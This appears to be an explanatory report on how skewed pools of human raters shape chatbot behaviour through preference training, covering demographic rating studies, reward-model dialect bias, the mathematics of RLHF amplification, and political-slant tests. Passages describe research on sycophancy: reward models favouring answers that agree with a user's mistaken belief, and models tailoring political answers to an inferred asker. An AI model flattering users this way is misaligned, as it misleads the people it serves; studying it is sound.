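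People within each group disagreed a lot about what was toxic. Ali and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Women's ratings therefore differed slightly from men's on average, but women didn't share a single view of what counts as toxic.

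Each answer had only about three raters, too few to show which answers men and women rated differently. The group averages are still comparable because the researchers assigned answers at random. A bigger limitation is that only 46 of the 1,095 raters were over 60, so the study provides very little evidence about older people, the group most clearly missing from chatbots' user bases.

### Training models on one group's ratings

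Differences in ratings matter here only if they carry over into the trained models, so Ali and colleagues also trained models on one group's ratings at a time. They used direct preference optimisation on seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, with the same number of ratings from each of the two groups being compared. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers.

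Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than models trained on conservatives', and those trained on White raters' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black raters'. Training on ratings of one quality had no significant effect on the other.

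Conservatives and Black raters had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers, so the direction of these effects may seem odd. This is probably because people who are easier to satisfy reject fewer answers, so their ratings change the model less. But the results also depend on how GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it 85% of the time. Nobody asked the Black or conservative raters whether they liked the models trained on their ratings, which would have been a fairer test of whether those models served them worse.

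How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24.2 points. Replacing the ratings of each answer with the majority view cut it by 15.8, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed cut it by 3.9. The 8.4-point gap between the first two methods is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings, though some of it may arise because keeping every rating leaves more examples to learn from. Using a five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one had a smaller effect, gaining 4.4 points, about the same as the differences between groups.

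The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot for two reasons. All seven models lacked the usual safety restrictions, so they could become less toxic by a larger amount. Each comparison also set one group's ratings against another's without mixing them, while a real rater pool includes both men and women, even if the proportions are wrong.

### Letting people choose the topic

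Gender-related prompts are only a small part of what people ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 models in late 2023 and scored the answers. Participants picked their own topics, though some conversations had to be about their values or something controversial.

The models' rankings changed with the raters' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. But rankings also changed when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts are surely noise. Topics explain another part of the shifts, since one model did very well in controversial conversations and poorly in open ones,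 and people of different ages and regions raised different subjects. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a narrow group chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels of up to 100 people from their American sample and checked how well the whole sample liked each panel's favourite model. The sample tended to like the picks of all-male panels less than those of representative panels. It liked the picks of all-white panels slightly more, but those models left non-white people worse off, which shows that an average can hide harm to a minority. No model would have pleased everyone. Even the most popular one was people's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others.

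People do seem to share much of what they like. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of these raters and found that a model tuned to each person's own ratings did only marginally better than one tuned on everybody's.

The most direct evidence on age comes from a much larger study. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two unnamed models at once and pick the better one. The study covered 28 models and three age groups. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini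 2.5 Pro came first in the older group in both countries.

The largest measured gap in chatbot use in the United States is also between age groups, so this result should worry developers most, though it has some weaknesses. People again chose their own topics, so the difference in preferences may partly reflect what each generation asks about. Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so a tiny change in taste can move one of them several places. Petrova and colleagues also work for Prolific, which sells access to raters and gains if companies believe that demographics matter.

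Even a study this large has few votes per comparison once researchers split them by group and by pair of models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reanalysed votes from the same project for 15 of the models, including 2,998 votes from Republicans. That is about 29 votes for each possible pair of models, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 points per pair.

### Everyday requests in five countries

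To separate taste from topic, researchers have to show everyone the same answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov surveyed 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each sample to the country's population by age, gender, education and region. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for story ideas or productivity tips, and each person saw 20 of them. About 1,000 people in each country therefore saw each prompt, far more than in the other studies.

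For each prompt, people chose among four short answers in their own language. One was the standard answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model. Of the other three, two took opposite sides of a known divide in human values and one fell in the middle. Most prompts used one of two divides from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the second from concern with security to concern with self-expression. On the first divide, for example, a reply to someone grieving could appeal to faith or simply say that healing takes time.

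People's values varied widely within each country, but the spread looked much the same across countries. This is surprising because the same two divides clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suspect that everyday requests don't bring out national differences the way questions about God or abortion do. The toxicity study found no difference between Germans and Americans, which fits this explanation.

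The countries differed, however, in how often people chose the standard Llama answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice among four answers would give 25%. The main analysis of values excludes these choices, which were most of what Americans picked and about a third of what Indians picked. People in the five countries may therefore hold similar values about holiday tips and still disagree about how good a standard chatbot answer is. The survey doesn't show why. Professional translators translated the prompts and answers from English, and half the Indians read them in Hindi, so the wording may have mattered as much as the content.

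Zhang and colleagues also gave the prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned secular and towards self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, 60% to 80% of the sets had no traditional answer or, on the other divide, no security-minded one. If all the answers came from the usual process, even a perfectly representative rater pool would fail to teach the model what traditional people like, because raters can't reward answers they never see.

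Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment using the PRISM prompts. They had GPT-4o act as a rater with a fixed leaning, such as a preference for traditional answers, and trained models on its choices. With ordinary sets of answers, the trained models hardly changed. When the researchers instead asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the trained models beat the originals on the chosen leaning about 70% to 90% of the time.

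They used this method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas PRISM has one rater per prompt. Other researchers can use the dataset to compare how different groups judge the same answers without paying for a new survey.

### Whether preference training favours some countries

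If most models lean the same way, preference training is an obvious possible cause. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared small open models before and after this training. They gave each model 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely its answers matched each country's. Training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but made little difference relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil and Australia.

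American raters can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four finished chatbots learned from GPT-4's preferences and not directly from people's. The study also found that one reward model scored almost every other country below the United States, but the chatbot trained with it did not show this bias.

These models are now very old, and the later work by Zhang and colleagues only partly updates the result. It covers newer models and looks at ordinary answers instead of answers to survey questions, but it tests only finished models. It can therefore show that the models lean secular in English, and that some lean the other way in Hindi, but not which stage of training caused these leanings.

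### African American English

A skewed pool can also leave a reward model with few training examples of how some people write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 open reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, then repeated the test after a rule-based program had converted the prompts and answers into African American English. The models picked the better answer about four percentage points less often in the converted version, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly favoured refusing to reveal a partner's phone PIN when the request was in mainstream English, but favoured giving out a PIN when the request was in African American English.

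It is less clear whether reward models penalize African American English itself. All 17 models scored answers in mainstream English higher than machine translations of them into the dialect. But speakers of the dialect had rated the translations as only moderately natural, so the lower scores may have been due to awkward writing. On 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. That test was also flawed, because the texts were not answers to any prompt.

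These results show how well reward models score text in a dialect, but not which answers its speakers prefer. Mire and colleagues assumed that the better answer in mainstream English was still better after translation into the dialect, and did not ask Black raters to choose between the answers.

Speakers of African American English seem to get worse service. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI agent running on GPT-4o for tasks such as returning shop orders. The agent completed 50.6% of the tasks for speakers of standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, though that group included only 22 speakers of the dialect. Completion rates for young people in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from those for young Americans. The study doesn't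 trace the gap to preference data. The tests by Ryan and colleagues suggest another source, because the gap they found between American, Indian and Nigerian English opened mostly while models were learning to imitate example answers, before any preference training.

### Which questions divide groups

Groups probably differ least over whether an answer should be correct, clear and useful. PRISM's raters scored the importance of such qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little spread. Obvious safety failures also seem rare enough that raters seldom have anything to disagree about. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of those on which model was better overall. A skewed pool of raters should do little damage to these parts of a chatbot's behaviour, at least in language that the reward model handles well.

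Some groups differ on whether an answer is toxic, stereotyped or emotionally aware, but the gaps are small, around 5 to 11 points in the toxicity study. The same is true of political and ethnic groups when people judge a whole conversation. Individuals disagree far more than groups do. PRISM's raters scored the importance of a chatbot sharing their values at an average of 54 out of 100, with scores spread across most of the scale.

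Preferences for one chatbot or standard answer over another show the widest gaps, both between age groups and between countries. Automatic checks can't replace these judgements, which cover the whole response, including tone, length and fit with local life. None of these studies set out to recruit non-adopters, who have different tasks in mind, so the size of the gaps among them is still unknown.

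## Calculating how far a skewed rater pool moves a model

Most studies find only modest gaps between groups who judge the same answers, but even modest gaps can matter because the usual training method can turn a narrow preference among raters into a strong one in the chatbot's answers. When raters are closely divided, a change in the pool that barely affects their overall verdict can therefore change the chatbot a great deal.

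### Two groups and two answers

Suppose 70% of group A and 25% of group B prefer answer X to answer Y. These figures are illustrative, and the 45-point gap is much wider than most of the gaps researchers have measured. If group A supplies a share $a$ of the comparisons, the share that X wins is

$$P = 0.70\,a + 0.25\,(1-a)$$

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reward model with no information about the raters learns only this weighted average. X wins 47.5% of the comparisons if each group supplies half of them, and 56.5% if group A supplies 70%.

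Under the Bradley-Terry formula, X's reward minus Y's is the logarithm of the odds $P/(1-P)$, which is about −0.10 for the even pool and +0.26 for the skewed one.

The reinforcement learning step then combines this reward with the penalty for straying from the starting model, whose strength is $\beta$. In the ideal solution, the trained model gives X and Y in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(X)}{\pi(Y)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(X)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(Y)} \times \left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

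Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives X and Y equally often. The chatbot's odds of giving X are then the raters' odds of preferring X, raised to the tenth power. For the even pool, the odds are $0.905^{10} \approx 0.37$, so the chatbot gives X about 27% of the time. For the skewed pool, they are $1.299^{10} \approx 13.7$, so it gives X about 93% of the time. A nine-point difference between the rater pools therefore produces a 66-point difference in how often the chatbot gives X.

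The result depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Chatbot gives X, even pool | Chatbot gives X, 70% of pool from group A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 56.5% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 93% |
| 0.04 | 8% | over 99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the chatbot reproduces the raters' split only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is indifferent between the answers. They ran experiments with $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. In training for mathematical reasoning, *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes 0.04 as substantially larger than its usual setting, so 0.1 doesn't seem extremely low. The comparison is rough because $\beta$ has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. A developer who doubled every reward would have to double $\beta$ to get the same chatbot.

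### Why optimisation enlarges the shift

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to maximise its average reward. If X always scores slightly higher than Y, giving Y instead of X lowers that average. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give X every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this collapse onto one answer to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

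Lambert explains that training a model to copy examples encourages it to cover all the kinds of answer they contain, while reinforcement learning can lead it to settle on one kind that scores well. If 56.5% of the examples were X, a model that copied them perfectly would give X 56.5% of the time.

Real training could move a model even further than the ideal solution would. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that only mark an answer as valid or not. It predicts that if a model can't reproduce the ideal mix of answers exactly, a small $\beta$ will push it towards earning more reward but giving fewer kinds of answer.

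A reward model can also affect answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot drafts N answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose every X scores slightly higher than every Y, and the chatbot drafts each equally often. With four drafts, the user gets Y only if all four are Y, so X appears 94% of the time. If Y scores slightly higher instead, X appears 6% of the time. The size of the difference in scores doesn't affect these percentages.

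The best experimental evidence for this mechanism comes from a study of flattery rather than of differences between groups. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used prompts in which a user states a mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers, made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others as N grew. The difference in average score therefore predicted the direction in which behaviour would move, whatever caused the difference.

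### The tipping point

In the example, X and Y tie when group A supplies $0.25/0.45$, or 55.6%, of the comparisons. Y has the higher reward below that share, and X has the higher reward above it.

To see whether real differences in use could move the pool past this threshold, we can convert measured usage rates into shares of the pool. We assume that the two groups are equal in size and that each user supplies the same number of comparisons. The preferences are still the invented 70% and 25%.

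The rates of frequent AI use at work that Bloom and Makridis found would make Democrats 54.6% of the pool. The rates of chatbot use in Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) would make adults under 30 about 74% of a pool shared with people aged 65 and over. Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 31% for the younger group and 7% for the older, so the younger group would make up about 82% of a pool of daily users.

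| Source of the pool's mix | Group A's share | Comparisons X wins | Reward difference | Chatbot gives X ($\beta = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 27% |
| Party, frequent AI use at work | 54.6% | 49.6% | −0.02 | 46% |
| Tipping point | 55.6% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Age, any chatbot use | 74% | 58.4% | +0.34 | 97% |
| Age, daily chatbot use | 82% | 61.7% | +0.48 | 99% |

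The party gap raises X's share of the answers from 27% to 46%, which is still less than half. This small skew has a large effect because the invented preferences put the population close to a tie. In practice, a developer would need more than 50,000 comparisons of this one pair to distinguish 49.6% from 50%, so a real reward model might easily put the wrong answer ahead. With the much smaller party gap among all adults, Democrats would make up 50.5% of the pool, and the chatbot would give X in 29% of its answers.

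The age gap is easily large enough to change the result. But this calculation compares only the youngest and oldest adults, leaving out everyone between 30 and 64, who would probably have intermediate tastes and supply many of the ratings. There is also no evidence that the two age groups split 70 to 25 on ordinary requests.

When the groups' preferences differ less, a skewed pool can reverse the result only if the population is almost evenly divided. The shift in the result equals the skew multiplied by the gap in preferences. If young and old raters differ by ten percentage points and the young supply 74% of comparisons instead of 50%, X's share of the wins moves by 2.4 points.

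That can still matter when $\beta$ is small, especially on questions that divide raters almost evenly. If 55% of the young and 45% of the old prefer X, an even pool splits equally, but the skewed pool leads the chatbot to give X 72% of the time. With 75% and 65%, the gap between the groups is the same, but the chatbot gives X more than 99% of the time with either pool.

### More than two answers

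Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model, trained on comparisons from a mixture of people, ranks a chatbot's many possible answers by their Borda count, the score used in a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers, if raters compare randomly chosen pairs.

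With two answers, the Borda count picks the majority's choice, but with three it can pick a different one. Suppose group A supplies 60% of the comparisons and ranks the answers X, Y, Z, while group B supplies 40% and ranks them Y, Z, X. X beats each of its rivals 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, so its average is 70%. The reward model puts Y first, although most raters like X best.

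In this example, group A must supply more than two-thirds of the comparisons before X overtakes Y. If nobody saw Z, just over half would be enough. So the threshold depends on which answers the company shows raters, as well as on who the raters are. The Borda count isn't necessarily unfair to group B here, since Y is a compromise that nobody ranks last.

The Borda count takes no account of how strongly people feel, however. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom are well-off. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that 80% of the raters are well-off and lose one point of satisfaction from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain ten points. Mentioning it raises average satisfaction by

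$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2 \text{ points}$$

but loses 80% of the comparisons, because a click counts the same whether the rater cares a lot or a little. Raising low-income students' share of the pool to 45% would not be enough to change the outcome.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons of this kind. The standard method recovers it if people's tastes vary in the same way for every answer. It is most likely to misrank answers that matter a lot to one group and very little to everyone else.

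### How much satisfaction training can lose

Siththaranjan and colleagues assumed that each person always picks the answer they like better. Real people are less consistent, and a reward model can partly infer how strong their preferences are from how consistently they choose. Someone who cares a lot will choose the same answer nearly every time, while someone who hardly cares will choose it only slightly more than half the time.

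Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much a training method can lose despite this clue. In their model, each person's satisfaction with an answer is a number $u$ from 0 to 1, and the person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(u_1-u_2)}}$$

where a higher $k$ means that choices follow satisfaction more reliably. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average satisfaction the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method could deliver only half of what was possible.

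If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

This is about 1.1 when $k$ is 1, 2.5 when $k$ is 5, and 5 when $k$ is 10. More raters don't help, because the bound holds even with an unlimited number of them.

Their proof uses a population with a small, passionate minority. In a simple version, let $k$ be 5. For 20% of people, X gives a satisfaction of 1 and every other answer gives 0. For the other 80%, X gives 0 and every other answer gives 0.1. Average satisfaction is 0.20 with X and 0.08 with any other answer, so X is two and a half times as good. Yet X wins only 50.07% of its comparisons, because the minority's near-certain choices for X are almost canceled out by the majority's weaker preference against it. A tiny adjustment to the numbers makes every comparison an exact tie, and the data then contain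 no sign that X is better.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest possible distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the chatbot may stray from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about $k$ when $k$ is large, which is twice the minimum, and at most the square of the minimum. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially with $k$.

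That last result requires most comparisons to involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives, which is unusual. The reward model then fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers that the chatbot can realistically produce. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when raters compare answers typical of the starting model, which is closer to common practice. They also apply their bounds to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with the same statistical method, and find that the top model could satisfy the average user much less than one ranked below it.

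Actual losses may be much smaller than these worst cases. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. With Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, which means the group got about 78% of the satisfaction it would have got from its best fixed choice. Chatbot answers vary in many more ways than four coffees do, so this result is only a rough guide.

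Gölz and colleagues assume that the raters are a random sample of the users, so a skewed pool can add to these losses. In the example with a 20% minority and an 80% majority, suppose the minority supplies only 10% of the comparisons. X then wins 44% of them instead of 50%. If X has a single rival, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the two equally often, the trained chatbot gives X 8% of the time instead of 51%.

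### Why a representative pool can still overrule a minority

A perfectly representative pool would prevent that extra loss, but it would not give each group its share of the answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) considers a pool in which 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives both kinds of answer equally often, the trained chatbot would give direct answers 98% of the time. People who prefer caveats and are also in the minority on formality and level of detail could get answers that match none of their three preferences.

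Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model to write film reviews for a pool of raters in which the majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied everyone, but the trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length. Chakraborty and colleagues also proved that the mismatch between a group's own reward model and the shared one has a minimum size, which depends on how distinctive the group's tastes are and shrinks as its share of the pool grows. Better representation therefore helps a group, but it can't remove the mismatch unless everyone in the pool agrees.

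Nash learning doesn't solve this problem either. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two groups are nearly equal in size, RLHF and Nash learning without a penalty both give the slightly larger group its favourite answer every time. Picking a rater at random and giving that person's favourite answer would be exactly proportional. But no method can do this reliably from comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparison data.

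Giving everyone the same mix of answers limits how well a chatbot can satisfy users with different preferences. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers. Each user gets a satisfaction of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other, so average satisfaction is 0.5 whatever the mix. If the chatbot can tell the types apart, it can give each user the preferred answer and raise the average to 1.

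For this reason, Coyne warns that choosing appropriate raters isn't enough if the reward model can't account for the spread of their preferences. Some evidence also suggests that the number of raters from a group poorly predicts how well models match its views. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) examined a content-moderation dataset in which the largest group of raters, 169 people, came from sub-Saharan Africa, yet the models' judgements were systematically distant from theirs. Models from different organisations showed nearly the same pattern, which suggests that the cause came before any training on the task. Labelling offensive comments differs from choosing between chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to infer a model's leanings from the makeup of the rater pool alone.

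### What weakens the effect in practice

A tipping point exists only if most of group A prefers one answer and most of group B prefers the other. If 70% of A and 60% of B prefer X, a majority prefers X in any mix of the two groups, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the chatbot gives X at least 98% of the time. The two groups probably prefer the same answer for many requests, since people mostly agree that an answer should be correct and clear.

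Groups also compete less for influence over the reward model when they send different prompts. Suppose only group A asks about essay deadlines, only group B asks about pensions, and each group rates the answers to its own questions. The model can then learn what A prefers in answers about deadlines and what B prefers in answers about pensions, without averaging the two. If B is underrepresented in the pool, the model would still have fewer comparisons about pensions and would rely partly on comparisons from similar prompts, so A's preferences could still influence the answers to B's questions. Gölz and colleagues treat each prompt separately, so their analysis leaves out this spillover.

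A starting model that strongly favours one answer is harder to move. If it gives X 1% of the time, training on the even pool lowers that to 0.4%, and training on the skewed pool raises it to 12%. For a starting model that gives X half the time, the figures are 27% and 93%. Shapira and colleagues show more generally that the effect of a tilted reward disappears as the starting model's probability of giving one answer approaches 100%.

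Strong initial leanings may be common. When Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-7B, a small open model, write two answers to the same prompt, it was often far more likely to produce one than the other. But they compared exact texts, and long texts are much less probable than short ones because they contain more words. So a model can strongly favour one exact wording and still have no strong leaning between, for example, formal and informal answers. Where a strong leaning exists, it protects users from a skewed rater pool only by making the starting model's bias harder to correct.

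The formulas also assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, while developers have limited data and often stop training early. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same biased target.

Finally, the other signals that companies mix with human ratings can dilute the effect. Suppose ratings supply a quarter of the total reward and the other signals are neutral between X and Y. The chatbot then gives X 44% of the time with the even pool and 66% with the skewed one. If the other signals favour Y by half a point of reward, the figures fall to 2% and 4%, so the makeup of the rater pool hardly matters.

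## Finding out whether user skew explains political slant

Popular chatbots lean left on most tests, and one possible reason is that too many of the people who rate their answers also lean left. Checking this requires separating three claims: that models lean left on a particular test, that people perceive them as leaning left, and that skewed users or raters cause the lean. The evidence for the first two is good, but both could be true even if every rater pool matched the public.

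### Tests of political slant

Political slant is a systematic lean of a model's answers towards one political side, as measured by a particular test. Many researchers test for it with questionnaires written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a 16-question quiz from Pew. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. The mainstream chatbots that answered still leaned left, much as they had in 2024, although politics in Washington had moved right. The exception was Grok, which had shifted noticeably to the right on the Political Compass, though Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

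The Washington Post looked at short written answers instead. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes how the newspaper put political questions to six models and checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model:

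| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of its answers. GPT-5.5 gave a purely right-leaning answer only once. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-leaning ones.

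These percentages probably exaggerate the lean in ordinary use. The Post limited the models to 30 words, barely enough for one argument. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the results, and Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context. Some questions also lacked a natural right-leaning answer. Only Gemini offered an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory, and many Republicans would presumably reject that argument too. But every model had the same word limit and the same questions, so those conditions can't explain why GPT-5.5 gave one-sided answers more than ten times as often as Gemini.

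A larger test by the company Forum AI used more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. The tests largely agree about most of the big chatbots, but they differ on whether Grok leans left or right.

### Why questionnaires and open-ended answers disagree

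A test that accepts only "agree" or "disagree" can turn a faint preference into a strong one. If a model gave the left-leaning option a probability of 52% on every question, a test that recorded the likelier option would put it at the far left of the scale, although the same model might give both sides equal space in an essay. Brookings recorded the most frequent of three answers, which also exaggerates preferences, but less. With two options, a model that picks the left-leaning one 70% of the time would be recorded as picking it about 78% of the time.

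Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, before and after the training that made it a chatbot. Before that training, the model completed a sentence about "Medicare for All" by attacking the policy and one about abortion access by arguing for it. Afterwards, it described the health policy neutrally and listed arguments for and against abortion access. Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from forcing models to choose. This can't be the whole explanation, because people also see a left lean in answers that models write freely. But it is a good reason not to treat a questionnaire score as a description of everyday answers.

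Questionnaires also give a model clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six leading models on the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided the parties. The only thing they varied was how the asker was introduced:

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which models answered more like Democrats |
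|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the unidentified person asking the questions, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which answer this person wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive questions, they picked the Democratic option 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the usual tests partly measure how models adapt to an imagined liberal academic. That is plausible, though a model might also have treated "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer as a conservative Republican. In either case, an anonymous questionnaire doesn't reliably show what answers a Republican gets after mentioning her politics.

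### Perceived slant

Perceived slant is the lean people report seeing, so it depends on the reader as well as the answer. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured it by asking 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions. They showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans and asked which way the answers leaned. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements in total.

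*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger left lean than Democrats did, and they saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models couldn't be distinguished from neutral. A year later, DeepSeek ranked second for one-sided answers in the Post's test, which used a newer model and much shorter answers.

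The researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall reports that people saw a clear left lean in every major model except Gemini, and that Grok now scored furthest left. Republicans again saw more slant than Democrats, who saw a left lean in three of the five models.

Hiding the models' names was a sensible precaution because people already have opinions about chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. After reading messages alleging such a bias, more people in both parties believed it, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant.

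Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed models to be neutral. The answers contained more words such as "complex" and "sides", and readers, particularly Republicans, saw less slant. They also found the answers better and were more willing to use the model.

In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. People may be quicker to call an answer neutral if they already like it, which would inflate this result. But the experiment with the neutral instruction supports the same finding, and this is some evidence against the theory that Democratic raters push chatbots to the left. If Democrats prefer neutral answers, having too many of them among the raters would do little to make a model partisan.

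### How the mix of judges affects the verdict

When both parties see a left lean, changing the mix of Republican and Democratic judges changes only its measured size, but when they disagree about the direction, it can also reverse the measured direction. For example, if Republicans place an answer two points left of centre and Democrats place it one point right, a panel with equal numbers of each puts it half a point left on average, while a panel that is 70% Democratic and 30% Republican puts it 0.1 points right.

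The same applies when people judge whether they approve of an answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans recruited through Prolific rated answers to questions on 20 divisive issues, such as gun control and immigration. The researchers took the questions from Reddit and grouped people by their position on each issue, not by party. The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

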